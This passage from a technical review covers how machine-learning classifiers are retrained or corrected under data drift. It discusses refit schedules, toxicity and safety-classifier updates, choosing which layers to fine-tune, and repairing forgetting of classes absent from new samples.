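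Retraining changed the weights and also used more samples, so the two averages alone do not show which mattered more. In another test, with the network fixed, accuracy in telling the eight unseen families apart rose from 65% with one labelled example per family to 77% with ten, but only to 78% with 20. Further examples would probably have added little without a change in the weights. Guldemir and colleagues did not test fine-tuning on the first ten samples, which could have given a result between the two averages.

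Retraining is also risky because the system labels the additional samples itself, and some of these labels will be wrong if the first prototype is poor. For known families that had changed over time, the system simply added prototypes, which raised the average F1 score from 0.90 to 0.95.

### How often should a team retrain?

Dasari also compared schedules for refitting the linear classifier, in 3,933 runs with a budget of up to 20 refits each. One schedule spread the refits evenly over time, another triggered a refit when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and a third triggered one when ADWIN, a statistical detector, found a change in the error rate. Between refits, some models took a small gradient step after every labelled sample, while others stayed frozen.

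When models kept updating in small steps, the refitting schedule made no practical difference. Dasari counted a difference as practical if it exceeded both 2 percentage points and half a standard deviation. None of the 54 comparisons met this threshold, even those with a model that was never refitted. When models stayed frozen between refits, 44 of the 54 comparisons met it.

The best policy beat never refitting by 15 to 55 points. That gain comes largely from refitting at all rather than from the choice of policy, since the averages of the three policies differed by only 4 to 13 points.

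The fixed schedule led under abrupt and gradual drift, but not under recurring drift. When the data switched back and forth between two rules every 1,000 samples, refitting when the error reached a threshold gave 60% accuracy and the fixed schedule gave 56%, but the difference is too uncertain to say which is better. Each policy had only five refits, so none could respond to every switch and still have refits left for false alarms.

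A refit also takes time, and the old model stays in service until the new one is ready. Dasari's simulation allowed only one refit at a time. In one setting, refits were scheduled every 500 samples, but each took 520 samples to train and deploy, so the simulation skipped every second refit and ran only about 10 of the 20 budgeted. A team can avoid this by keeping training and deployment together shorter than the interval between refits. Under abrupt or gradual drift, the delay itself lowered the fixed schedule's accuracy by less than one point.

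Long delays even helped the error-threshold policy. With short delays, random errors triggered an average of 11.7 refits before the drift, leaving none for afterwards. Long delays prevented many of these refits, and accuracy after an abrupt drift rose from 49% to 72%. Limiting how often an alarm can trigger retraining should bring much of the same benefit without the delay.

These results require a label for every sample immediately after the prediction. In the Android experiments, 50 labels a month covered about 1% of the apps. Continuous updates made the schedule irrelevant for Dasari, but a malware team can rarely make them.

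Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, argues that teams should replace fixed schedules with a rule based on costs. If the data have changed with probability P, waiting has an expected cost of P times the loss from using an outdated model. Retraining is worthwhile if this exceeds its own cost:

P > cost of retraining / loss from an outdated model

Suppose retraining costs $1,000 and an outdated model would lose $500 a day for ten days, or $5,000. The team should then retrain once a harmful change is more than 20% likely.

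Katz gives no experiments. In Dasari's experiments, the alarms often went off without a real change or missed a gradual one, so they would have given poor estimates of P. Katz suggests a more direct check, which is to regularly train a small model on recent data and compare it with the deployed one. If the small model is clearly better, the deployed one is probably outdated. If both are poor, the problem may be in the features, the labels or the data pipeline, which retraining would not fix. This check needs recent labels, but not a full retraining.

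### Updating a toxicity classifier on selected comments

In content moderation, a small group of comments can change while the overall mix looks the same. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a toxicity classifier on older comments from the Civil Comments dataset and tested it on comments from 2017. The overall distance between the old and new texts was 0.08, far below the alarm level of 0.30. But the share of comments attacking people for their identity had risen by 3.3 percentage points, and the classifier missed more toxic comments than before.

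When any of several such measures passes its limit, the system updates the classifier on 800 comments. The intended mix is 280 toxic comments that the classifier rates as least toxic, 200 toxic comments related to identity, 200 harmless comments that it rates as most toxic, and 120 comments it is least certain about. A second experiment started from a classifier trained on another set of online comments and updated it for DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to be hard to detect.

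The table gives the results before and after the update. The shares of harmless comments wrongly flagged follow from the other reported figures.

| Measure | Civil Comments, before | Civil Comments, after | DynaHate, before | DynaHate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments caught | 84.5% | 87.8% | 71.1% | 85.2% |
| Harmless comments wrongly flagged | 22% | 21% | 63% | 71% |
| Accuracy | 81.5% | 83.3% | 55.7% | 60.1% |

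On Civil Comments, the update caught more toxic comments without flagging more harmless ones. The larger gain on DynaHate is less useful than it looks, because the updated classifier also flagged 71% of the harmless comments. Flagging every DynaHate comment would catch all the toxic ones and be 55% accurate.

Part of the gain may come from a new threshold, the toxicity score above which the classifier flags a comment, rather than from the new weights. After the update, Xin and colleagues chose this threshold using labelled comments from the new data, aiming to catch 85% of toxic comments. The old classifier kept a threshold chosen on old data. The result on DynaHate is almost exactly the 85% target, and moving the old classifier's threshold might have achieved much of it. Comparing the update with that simpler fix would have shown how much the fine-tuning added.

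Xin and colleagues also report that their selected comments worked better than 800 random ones, half of them toxic. The published figures do not support a fair comparison, because they imply that the share of toxic comments in each test set differed between the two updates. The implied share was 50% for the selected update and 33% for the random one on Civil Comments, and 55% and 43% on DynaHate.

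This selection also saves less work than the method for Android apps, because it shortens the training without reducing the labelling. It ranks toxic and harmless comments separately, so somebody has to label all the candidates before the system can choose among them.

### Correcting verdicts before changing the classifier

A moderation team can also correct a classifier's verdicts without changing its weights. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) do this for safety classifiers, which decide whether an application may show a language model's response to a user. They train two small linear models on the classifier's internal signals. One estimates the probability that a "safe" verdict is wrong, and the other estimates the probability that an "unsafe" verdict is wrong. If an error is more likely than not, the system reverses the verdict.

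Unlike recalibration, these corrections can change how a classifier ranks cases, because the internal signals contain information missing from the final score. In every test, a version that used only the final score caught fewer of the unsafe cases that the classifier had missed.

The corrections raised agreement with the moderation policy by 1 to 13 percentage points in all six combinations of three classifiers and two datasets. They caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe cases that the classifiers had missed. The policy judgments used to train and score the corrections came from a language model. When Sandoval and Topcu scored the results against human labels instead, agreement improved in four of the six combinations.

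They then simulated drift by mixing a new category of harmful content into the traffic of one classifier, Llama-Guard-3, and did this ten times for each of ten categories. After an alarm, the system got 300 labels and refitted the two small models. It accepted the result if, on a separate set of 300 cases, the share of unsafe cases caught was at most 5 points lower than before the drift and the share of safe cases blocked was at most 5 points higher. Otherwise it added labels and tried again, up to four times in total.

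This succeeded in 79 of the 100 episodes, with a median of 600 labels and no change to the classifier. With all the labels the dataset could supply, the number rose to 87. But many episodes probably needed little repair. The refitted models caught more unsafe cases than the previous ones in only 44 of the 79, and the median improvement was 1.4 points.

Sandoval and Topcu treated fine-tuning the classifier as a last resort and tried it in one of the episodes that refitting could not repair. They trained it five times on 480 labelled cases, with a different random seed each time. The fine-tuned classifier caught 6.3 percentage points more of the unsafe cases on average, but in four of the five runs it blocked too many safe ones. After they refitted the small models to the fine-tuned classifier with 300 further labels, all five runs met both standards on a large test set.

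The most relevant test for continuing drift introduced one new category after another. Across five sequences, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 0 repairs succeeded. Three sequences ended when refitting failed and the classifier needed fine-tuning. The other two ended because the next category did not set off an alarm. After each repair, the monitor treated the earlier harmful content as part of normal traffic, so the new content no longer stood out. Without an alarm, the system requested no labels, so nobody would have known whether it was missing harmful content. Labelling a small random sample of traffic would guard against this.

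### When the model beneath the classifier changes

In some moderation systems, a language model turns each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and a small classifier takes those numbers as input. Replacing or updating the language model changes the classifier's inputs even when the comments stay the same.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated drift by adding random noise to the embeddings of comments. At a noise level of about 0.02, the AUC of a toxicity classifier fell from 85% to 50%, no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8. Monitoring confidence alone would therefore give little warning of this failure, but testing on a small labelled set would reveal it.

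The experiment does not show that tiny changes are enough to cause this. Sahoo and colleagues say the noise turns each embedding by about one degree, but their own formula gives about 31 degrees. Each embedding has a length of 1 and consists of 896 numbers. The noise changes every one of them, so the noise has a total length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6.

Sahoo and colleagues also report an equally severe collapse when they add the same small vector to every embedding. This result is hard to explain, because the addition should shift all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount and leave their ranking, and therefore the AUC, almost unchanged. They acknowledge that it is also unknown how much real model updates change embeddings.

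The advice to retrain the classifier with every update of the language model is still sensible, and following it does not always require new labels. If the meaning of "toxic" has not changed, the team can run its stored comments through the new language model and train on the resulting embeddings with the old labels. The classifier's old weights may be a poor starting point, because the same position in an embedding can represent something different in the new model. Training from scratch takes little effort, since the classifier is small and the comments are already labelled.

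## Which weights should be changed, and by how much?

Retraining only the small classifier on top of a fixed language model changes very few weights, while full fine-tuning can change all of them. With few labels, training one part of a network often works better than training the whole network, but which part is best to train depends on what has drifted.

### Matching the layers to the drift

*Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022; not the Hare and Tortoise team) trained one block of neighbouring layers at a time on the new samples and froze the rest. Its image networks had three or four blocks and a last layer, and most of the experiments in this table used 400 to 5,000 new labels.

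| What changed | No update | All layers trained | Best single part | Which part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, noise or frost on photographs, 10 classes | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% | First block |
| The same kind of damage, 1,000 classes | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% | First block |
| New kinds of animal within each class | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% | Middle block |
| New kinds of object within each class | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% | Middle block |
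| Class numbers reversed, so 0 becomes 9 | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% | Last layer |
| Background no longer predicts the type of bird | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% | Last layer |
| Gender no longer predicts hair colour | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% | Last layer |

The last two tasks have only two classes, and the old models score well below the 50% that guessing would give, so these figures are probably accuracies for the worst-classified group of images rather than averages.

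Training only the best part of the model beat full fine-tuning by almost 8 points for reversed labels, but by just 0.4 for new kinds of animal, which is within the variation between runs. For damaged photographs, training the first block helped even with one labelled image per class, and its lead shrank as the number of labels grew.

Damaged photographs and new kinds of animal are both forms of covariate shift, but they require fine-tuning different layers. To choose the layers, a team needs to know whether the drift changed the raw signal or what the signal depicts.

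Training the wrong layer can result in much lower accuracy than training all of them. In another test, Lee and colleagues added random noise to the weights of one part of a working network and then trained one part at a time. When the noise was in the first block, training that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for training the whole network and 33.7% for training only the last layer.

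### Why one layer can be enough

Suppose a network has one hidden unit, which multiplies the input by b and replaces a negative result with zero. The network then multiplies the unit's output by v. With b = 1 and v = 3, an input of 2 gives 6. If a faulty sensor now reports −2 instead, the hidden unit returns 0, and no value of v can recover the 6, but changing b to −1 restores it.

If the correct output changes from 6 to −6 while the input stays at 2, the last layer has to change. Setting v to −3 works, but no value of b does, because the hidden unit never returns a negative number. Lee and colleagues prove the same for larger two-layer networks. A new first layer can undo any reversible linear change to the inputs, and a new last layer can undo any rescaling of the labels.

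Full fine-tuning could reach either solution, but with few samples it may reach a worse one. For example, a network without the ReLU step predicts v·(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃), where v = 1 and the b values are 2, 3 and 0. The true weights are 2, 3 and 4, but x₃ was always zero in the old data, so the network never learned the third weight. One new sample has x₁ = x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1 and a label of 4.

Training only the first layer sets b₃ to 4, which makes every weight correct. When both layers train, gradient descent with very small steps keeps v² − b₃² at its starting value of 1, so training ends at v = 2.13 and b₃ = 1.88. Their product is 4, which fits the sample, but the larger v also raises the weights of the two old inputs from 2 and 3 to 4.26 and 6.39.

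Lee and colleagues prove that full fine-tuning can have a higher error than first-layer training throughout the run when the new samples cover the new directions of the input but not all the old ones. Stopping early cannot remove the disadvantage in these cases.

### Training the last layer first

Fine-tuning with a badly initialized last layer can also spoil good features. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) calls this feature distortion. Suppose a network predicts v·(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), with b₁ = b₂ = 1, and the true weights on x₁ and x₂ are both 2. The features are perfect, so setting v = 2 would make the predictions correct. However, the last layer is new and starts at v = 0, and the new samples vary only in x₁.

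Linear probing finds v = 2, which is correct for both inputs. Full fine-tuning raises v and b₁ together until their product is 2, ending near v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. Training on these samples doesn't change b₂, so the weight on x₂ ends at 1.25 instead of 2. The fully fine-tuned network fits the new samples perfectly but is wrong about inputs unlike them.

The remedy is to train the last layer alone first, and then all the layers together. In the example, the second stage starts at v = 2, where the loss is already zero, so the features don't change. Kumar and colleagues compared the three methods on networks pretrained on large image collections. They tested each method on data like the training samples and on ten shifted datasets.

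| Method | Data like the training samples | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Stopping earlier did not solve the problem. Full fine-tuning reached 61.3% and linear probing 67.1%, even with the stopping point and learning rate chosen on the shifted test data.

These experiments used at least 20,000 training samples and a new last layer for each task. A drifted classifier usually already has a last layer for the right classes, so there is less to gain from training that layer first unless classes have been added or the labelling rule has changed. The results of Ji and colleagues on image sequences fit this explanation. Training the last layer first beat plain fine-tuning by 64% to 61% after the label swap, but tied with it on the other four artificial sequences.

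The label-swap gain also depended on the network. It was about 6 points for the four densely connected networks, in which each layer passes its output to all later layers in its block, and about 1 point for the other eight.

When the old network lacks a needed feature, training in two stages first teaches the last layer to compensate by giving the old features the wrong weights. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study an alternative that refits the last layer continually while the earlier weights change slowly. A nearly unused hidden unit, with weights close to zero, can then learn the missing feature while the other units barely change.

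In their setting, this takes a number of samples proportional to the number of inputs, regardless of how many features the old network already has. Training the last layer first leaves some error, as their simulation confirms. The proof assumes that exactly one feature is missing and that the last layer learns infinitely faster than the rest. A team can approximate the method by giving the last layer a higher learning rate.

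### Letting the gradients choose

Finding the best block by trial takes one training run per block. Lee and colleagues also tested an automatic rule, Auto-RGN, that needs only one run. For each group of weights, it computes the relative gradient norm:

RGN = ‖g‖ / ‖w‖

Here ‖g‖ is the size of the gradient and ‖w‖ is the size of the weights. At every epoch, the rule scales these ratios to between 0 and 1 and multiplies the learning rate of each group by its ratio. Layers whose gradients on the new samples are largest relative to their weights therefore change most.

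Over the seven datasets in the first table, fine-tuning only the best single part of the network beat full fine-tuning by 2.8 points on average, while Auto-RGN beat it by 0.8. For reversed labels, Auto-RGN reached 87.7%, compared with 93.8% for training only the last layer. On the bird and hair-colour tasks, Auto-RGN was no better than full fine-tuning.

Auto-RGN did less well in a later comparison, *Bio-inspired fine-tuning for selective transfer learning in image classification* (Davila, Colan and Hasegawa, 2026), which fine-tuned a 50-layer ResNet on nine datasets. It beat full fine-tuning on five, but its average was slightly lower, at 86.0% against 86.2%. The tasks and classes were new, so the comparison tests Auto-RGN outside the setting for which Lee and colleagues proposed it.

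The ratios may also reflect the network's design more than the drift. *Study of Training Dynamics for Memory-Constrained Fine-Tuning* (Quélennec, Hezbri and colleagues, 2025) found that the ranking of layers by gradient stayed largely the same across tasks and during training. For example, the first layer of each residual block typically had a much larger gradient than the layers after it. The paper's measure divides the gradient by memory use, whereas Auto-RGN divides it by the size of the weights, so the result only suggests that Auto-RGN could have the same problem. A team that still has old data can compute the ratios on both old and new samples and look for layers whose ratio is higher on the new ones.

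### Small added modules and low-rank updates

Instead of choosing among the existing weights, a team can freeze them all and add new ones. A side module is a small set of layers that runs beside an existing block and adds its output to the block's output. A low-rank update, known as LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

W_new = W + UV

If W has 128 rows and 576 columns, it contains 73,728 weights. A rank-4 correction has 128 × 4 weights in U and 4 × 576 in V, a total of 2,816. It can change the output in only four independent directions.

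One of Ji and colleagues' small networks shows how much the choices differ. It has three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, with 64, 128 and 512 output channels, followed by a last layer for ten classes. If the filters are 3 × 3 pixels, the network has 671,690 weights, which agrees with the 0.7 million they report.

| What trains | Trainable weights | Relative to the whole network |
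|---|---|---|
| All layers | 671,690 | 100% |
| First convolutional layer | 1,728 | 0.3% |
| Second convolutional layer | 73,984 | 11% |
| Third convolutional layer | 590,848 | 88% |
| Last layer | 5,130 | 0.8% |
| Normalisation layers and last layer | 6,410 | 1.0% |
| Rank-4 updates to the second and third layers, and last layer | 14,602 | 2.2% |
| Side modules narrowed to 8 channels, and last layer | 11,786 | 1.8% |
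| Full-width side modules, and last layer | 669,962 | 99.7% |

Side modules reduce the number of weights to train only if they are narrow or replace several layers with one. With 60 labeled samples, even the last layer has 85 weights per sample, so a team that trains only a small part of the model still has to choose a learning rate and a stopping point.

After the label swap, one-layer side modules and plain fine-tuning both reached 63% accuracy on the eight larger networks. Ji and colleagues report 63% for the side modules and 61% for fine-tuning, but the individual results show that the side-module average covers only those eight networks. On the other four artificial sequences, the side modules were 1 to 4 points behind fine-tuning on the same networks, with the largest gap when the last change was a rotation.

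Fine-tuning too few weights can lose the benefit of starting from the old model. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) tested networks that approximate solutions to physical equations, using 1,000 new samples. Training only the normalisation layers and the output layer, 0.05% of the weights, was no better than starting from random weights in any of four tests. Training added modules amounting to 5% of the weights came much closer to full fine-tuning, with an error of 0.0412 in one test, compared with 0.0387 for full fine-tuning. The task was regression, so the percentages may not apply to classifiers.

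### Holding the weights near their old values

A penalty of strength λ on the squared distance from the old weights works much like early stopping, but it continues to act however long training runs. Penalising the absolute changes instead of their squares leaves many weights exactly as they were.

Suppose the new samples alone would move one weight by 0.3 and another by 0.1. A squared penalty that halves every change would move them by 0.15 and 0.05. An absolute penalty that reduces every change by 0.2, stopping at zero, would move the first by 0.1 and leave the second unchanged. The absolute penalty therefore suits drift that affects a few weights strongly, while the squared penalty suits drift that affects many weights slightly.

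In a comparison by Davila and colleagues across nine datasets, the absolute penalty averaged 86.9%, the squared penalty 86.7%, plain fine-tuning 86.2%, LoRA 85.9% and linear probing 74.0%. The smallest dataset, 900 images of skin lesions, is the most relevant to scarce labels. On that dataset, LoRA reached 80.9%, the absolute penalty 80.6% and plain fine-tuning 78.9%, but the standard errors were about one percentage point, so the order is uncertain.

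A team can also apply the pull after training. *FRAMES-VQA* (2025) describes a method that blends the two sets of weights:

w = α·w_old + (1 − α)·w_tuned

Trying several values of α requires no further training, only a check on held-out samples.

The learning rate matters as much as the penalty. Lee and colleagues tried three rates for every method in their main experiments, usually a factor of ten apart. For the ten-class photographs, they used rates from 0.00001 to 0.001 when tuning a block or the whole network, and from 0.001 to 0.1 when tuning only the last layer. They trained for 10 to 15 epochs on most image tasks and kept the version that did best on held-out new samples.

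When Ji and colleagues updated a model period by period, lowering the learning rate from each period to the next almost always worked better than penalizing changes to the weights most important to earlier data. They suspect that a weight's importance to the old data poorly predicts its importance after the drift.

### Do these rules hold for current pretrained models?

With large pretrained models, the choice of layers often matters less, but full fine-tuning can still fail badly. Lee and colleagues trained CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions, on old data and then adapted it with either 100 labelled tissue images from a new hospital or 62 satellite images of Africa, one per class. The table compares plain gradient descent with AdamW, a version of Adam often used for such models.

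| Layers trained | Hospital, plain | Hospital, AdamW | Satellite, plain | Satellite, AdamW | Satellite, larger model, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 96.2% | 35.5% | 41.7% | 50.3% |
| All | 92.3% | 96.4% | 38.9% | 29.2% | 52.9% |
| Input layer | 95.6% | 96.9% | 36.0% | 41.8% | 50.1% |
| Last three blocks | 87.5% | 96.6% | 44.9% | 46.1% | 52.4% |
| Last layer | 90.1% | 96.7% | 36.9% | 42.6% | 52.3% |

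In the hospital test, where lighting and equipment had changed, training the input layer worked best with both optimisers. But the old model trained with AdamW was already 96.2% accurate, so there was little room for improvement. On the satellite images, full fine-tuning of the smaller model with AdamW reduced accuracy by over 12 points, while training the last three blocks raised it by 4 points. With the larger model, full fine-tuning did best, but by a margin too small to matter.

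Newer experiments partly support the link between the type of drift and which layers to change. Davila and colleagues used an automatic search to set a learning rate for each block. The search favoured early layers for general tasks, such as recognising digits and everyday objects, and late layers for specialised ones, such as telling aircraft models apart. The average accuracy of 88.3% is probably an overestimate, because they tested the five best settings for each dataset and reported the highest score.

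Ordinary fine-tuning tends to change the late layers most, whether or not the drift lies there. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) measured how far each layer's output moved in 15 language models. In 189 of 190 standard runs, the movement increased from the early layers to the late ones. Some of these runs gave early layers smaller steps or froze them, which favours that result. When Billa forced all layers to take equally large steps relative to their weights, the pattern remained in some models and disappeared in others. The fact that a layer moved most is therefore not evidence that the drift lies there. The study did not measure accuracy on drifted data, so it cannot show which layers should have moved.

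A team that wants to keep the network fixed can fit a linear probe to a middle layer as well as to the last one. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), a classifier trained on the frozen features of a pretrained image model did increasingly well with middle layers as the data differed more from the original training data. After full fine-tuning, the last layers were best again.

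When labels are very few, linear probing is a strong starting point. *FACT* (2026), which studies small sets of images selected for labelling, concludes that linear probing beats full fine-tuning in most such cases. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which linear probing could outperform full fine-tuning with very few samples, but full fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 samples per class. For a ten-class problem, that means more than 300 labels, far more than a few dozen.

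The labelled samples also have to represent the drift. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) measures this by dividing the distance from the labelled new samples to the old data by the distance from all the new data to the old data. A ratio far from 1 is a sign that the labelled samples exaggerate or understate the change. Computing the ratio requires no additional labels.

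### Choosing settings with 60 labels

Suppose a team has 60 labelled new samples for the update and a separate labelled set for the final test. The following procedure draws on the experiments above, although none of them tested it as a whole.

1. Look at the old model's errors and ask what changed. A new camera or file format points to the first block, new kinds of item within a class to a middle block, and a new labelling rule to the last layer.
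2. Compare three updates with the unchanged model: the last layer alone, the block that the suspected drift points to, and the last layer followed by all layers with a distance penalty. If the last layer is already the suspect, two updates are enough. If there are new classes, train the last layer first in every case.
3. Try three learning rates for each update, such as 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001, with rates 100 times as high when only the last layer trains. Start with one moderate value of λ, since a full search would produce more settings than 60 labels can distinguish.
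4. Divide the labels into five groups of 12, with the classes spread as evenly as possible. Train on four groups, measure the loss on the fifth after every epoch, and repeat until each group has been held out once. Three updates at three rates take 45 short runs. With 48 training samples in batches of 16, an epoch is only three steps, so 15 epochs are 45 steps.
5. Average the held-out losses and find the best combination of update, learning rate and number of epochs. If a smaller change does almost as well, choose that. At 80% accuracy, 60 labels give a standard error of about 5 points, so a lead of one or two points means little. If no update clearly beats the unchanged model, keep the old weights and collect more labels.
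6. Train once more on all 60 samples with the chosen settings, keeping the number of steps about the same. Then compare the result with the old model on the separate test set.

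## What can the updated model forget?

If a class makes up 2% of the new data, there is a 30% chance that a random set of 60 new samples contains no examples of it. Fine-tuning on such a set can leave the model almost unable to recognise the missing class, even if the old model recognised it well. The model can also become less accurate under the old conditions, which matters if those conditions return or still partly hold.

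### Species that have not yet appeared

A wildlife camera takes a picture when an animal passes, so nobody can choose which species appear in its first month of data. In *Holistic Transfer*, Tu, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied how this affects a classifier at a new site. They trained an image network on 181 species at 53 locations. For each of 21 new locations, they fine-tuned a copy on the earliest quarter of that location's training images, without any data from the original 53. The test images included species missing from that quarter.

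| Model | All test images | Present species | Present species, choosing only among them | Absent species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, unchanged | 35.7% | 35.7% | 58.4% | 26.4% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 35.4% | 51.1% | 52.7% | 1.9% |
| Tu and colleagues' method | 40.5% | 47.3% | 55.3% | 25.2% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed after plain fine-tuning, so a team that watched only this figure would have missed the collapse on absent species. Accuracy on present species rose because the fine-tuned model no longer gave absent species as answers. When both models could choose only among the present species, the fine-tuned model was worse than the old one at telling them apart.

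Such errors can be dangerous. In another test, Tu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 30 images of six harmless fungi, each of which has a toxic lookalike. The share of toxic fungi that the model classified as harmless rose from 46.7% to 96.7%. With their own method, the share was still 83.3%.

The method in the table freezes the last layer and adds distillation, which penalises the updated model for dividing probability among the absent classes differently from the old model. Distillation requires the old model but no old data. The method also trains several copies of the network, each without a few of the present classes, and averages their weight changes. Each copy becomes biased against different classes, but all of them adapt to the same new backgrounds and lighting, so averaging should cancel some of the bias and keep the adaptation. Some bias remains because no copy trains on the absent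 classes. Without distillation, the method's accuracy on those classes was only 13.3%.

Training the last layer first helps with some other problems, but it made this forgetting worse. Tu and colleagues tested it on Office-Home, a collection of images of 65 kinds of everyday object in several visual styles, with 35 kinds absent from the new samples. Accuracy on the absent kinds was 65.7% for the old model, 22.4% after plain fine-tuning and 15.6% after fine-tuning that trained the last layer first.

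Training on more images of the same classes doesn't keep the model from forgetting the classes absent from those images. In one Office-Home test with a fixed number of training steps, accuracy on the absent classes was 19.7% with a tenth of the new images and 9.1% with all of them.

### Biased scores and intact features

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. For each training sample, gradient descent raises the score of the correct class and lowers the others. A class with no new samples is never the correct answer, so training only lowers its score.

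In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) asked whether this bias alone explains the loss of accuracy or fine-tuning also damages the features. They took a network trained on photographs and fine-tuned it on sketches, paintings and other renditions of half its classes. Accuracy on the classes left out of fine-tuning fell from 23.8% to 3.5%.

They then tested the features without the last layer. They averaged the features of some held-out images in each class, including the absent ones, and assigned every test image to the class with the nearest average. With this class-mean classifier, accuracy on absent classes rose from 32.5% before fine-tuning to 50.5% after. Fine-tuning had improved the network's features for sketches in general, including sketches of classes it had seen only as photographs.

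The last layer also still separated the absent classes from one another. When Mai and colleagues restricted the network's predictions to absent classes, its accuracy rose from about 27% to 47%. Training had changed the last-layer weights of all absent classes in nearly the same direction, which lowered their scores together and largely preserved their order.

### Adding a constant to the scores

If the absent classes' scores are all too low by a similar amount, adding one constant γ to each of them can repair the model:

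new score = score + γ for absent classes; new score = score for present classes

Suppose a camera classifier can recognise deer, foxes and badgers, but the new samples contain no badgers. After fine-tuning, it gives these scores, and the team chooses γ = 1.5:

| Photograph | Deer | Fox | Badger | Badger + 1.5 | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.9 | Deer | Deer |
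| Fox | 2.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 2.3 | Fox | Fox |
| Badger | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4.3 | Deer | Badger |

The constant multiplies the odds of a badger against either other species by e^1.5, or about 4.5. If γ were 6, the classifier would label all three animals as badgers. If otters were absent as well, the constant would raise the badger and otter scores equally, so it could not correct confusion between the two.

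Mai and colleagues give two ways to choose γ without any samples of the absent classes. The first compares the scores of wrong answers. Wrong present classes and wrong absent classes have similar average scores in the old model, so a gap between them after fine-tuning is a sign of bias. For the deer photograph, the gap between fox and badger is 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.6. For the fox photograph, the gap between deer and badger is 2.2 − 0.8 = 1.4. Their average, 1.5, is the constant used in the table.

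The second way is to treat some of the present classes as absent, fine-tune the old model on the rest, and find the constant that balances accuracy between the two groups. Mai and colleagues repeat this three times with different splits and apply the resulting constant to the model fine-tuned on all the new samples.

The next table compares the results on the renditions, Office-Home, and eight varied image tasks for which CLIP was fine-tuned. The last row shows the best constant, chosen using the test labels, so it is an upper limit.

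| Method | Renditions: all | Renditions: absent | Office-Home: all | Office-Home: absent | CLIP tasks: all | CLIP tasks: absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 23.6% | 23.8% | 63.8% | 65.5% | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 43.3% | 3.5% | 53.5% | 22.4% | 62.8% | 39.1% |
| Tu and colleagues' method | 47.5% | 23.1% | 72.0% | 66.6% | 63.8% | 43.5% |
| Constant from the average gap | 55.9% | 30.5% | 65.0% | 44.9% | 66.8% | 48.2% |
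| Constant from the rehearsal | 57.1% | 54.0% | 72.2% | 63.1% | 57.4% | 67.8% |
| Best constant | 60.8% | 47.6% | 72.7% | 66.9% | 69.3% | 62.8% |

The average gap gave too small a constant in all three cases, but it always improved on plain fine-tuning. The rehearsal came closer on the first two collections but gave too large a constant on the CLIP tasks, where accuracy on the present classes fell from 86.4% to 47.1%. The average gap is therefore the safer default. A larger constant makes sense if missing an absent class would do serious harm, as with toxic fungi.

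### Where the constant falls short

The wildlife camera dataset is the main exception. When Mai and colleagues fine-tuned on it, accuracy on absent species fell from 25.9% to 0.6%. Accuracy when choosing only among absent species also fell, from 33.9% to 27.3%, and no constant can recover that part of the loss. The class-mean classifier stayed at about 32%, so the features seem intact, but they did not improve as they did with the renditions. Mai and colleagues attribute this to changes over time at each site, which made even images of the same species differ between the fine-tuning and test sets.

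Forgetting also depends on the choice of new samples. On Office-Home, fine-tuning on five similar classes lowered accuracy among the absent classes by 7.4 points, while fine-tuning on 25 similar classes raised it by 1.1 points.

The choice of optimiser can do more damage than either. Mai and colleagues plotted accuracy on present classes against accuracy on absent ones for every value of γ and measured the area under the curve, which is 1 for a perfect model. The old model scored about 0.5 on Office-Home, and fine-tuning it using plain gradient descent with momentum raised the area to 0.63. Adam with the same learning rate and the usual penalty on large weights reduced the area to 0.04, but Adam at a hundredth of that rate also reached 0.63. A team that uses Adam should therefore try a much lower learning rate before relying on a constant.

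The benefit of freezing the last layer is less certain than Tu and colleagues' results suggest. In their experiments, it raised accuracy on absent Office-Home classes from 22.4% to 43.4%. But Mai and colleagues found that it made the features worse, with class-mean accuracy on absent classes at 69.5%, compared with 75.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. They argue that this happens because, when the last layer is frozen, training can lower the scores of absent classes only by distorting the features.

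Another option is to prevent the bias during training. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) updated a pretrained model as labels arrived from cameras at fixed sites. At 20 sites, they compared the updates by average accuracy per species in the following period. The unchanged model reached 75.8%, while plain fine-tuning on all the labels so far reached only 53.2% and was worse at every site.

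Their remedy combines low-rank updates with a loss that takes class sizes into account:

loss = −log( n_y·exp(s_y) / Σ n_c·exp(s_c) )

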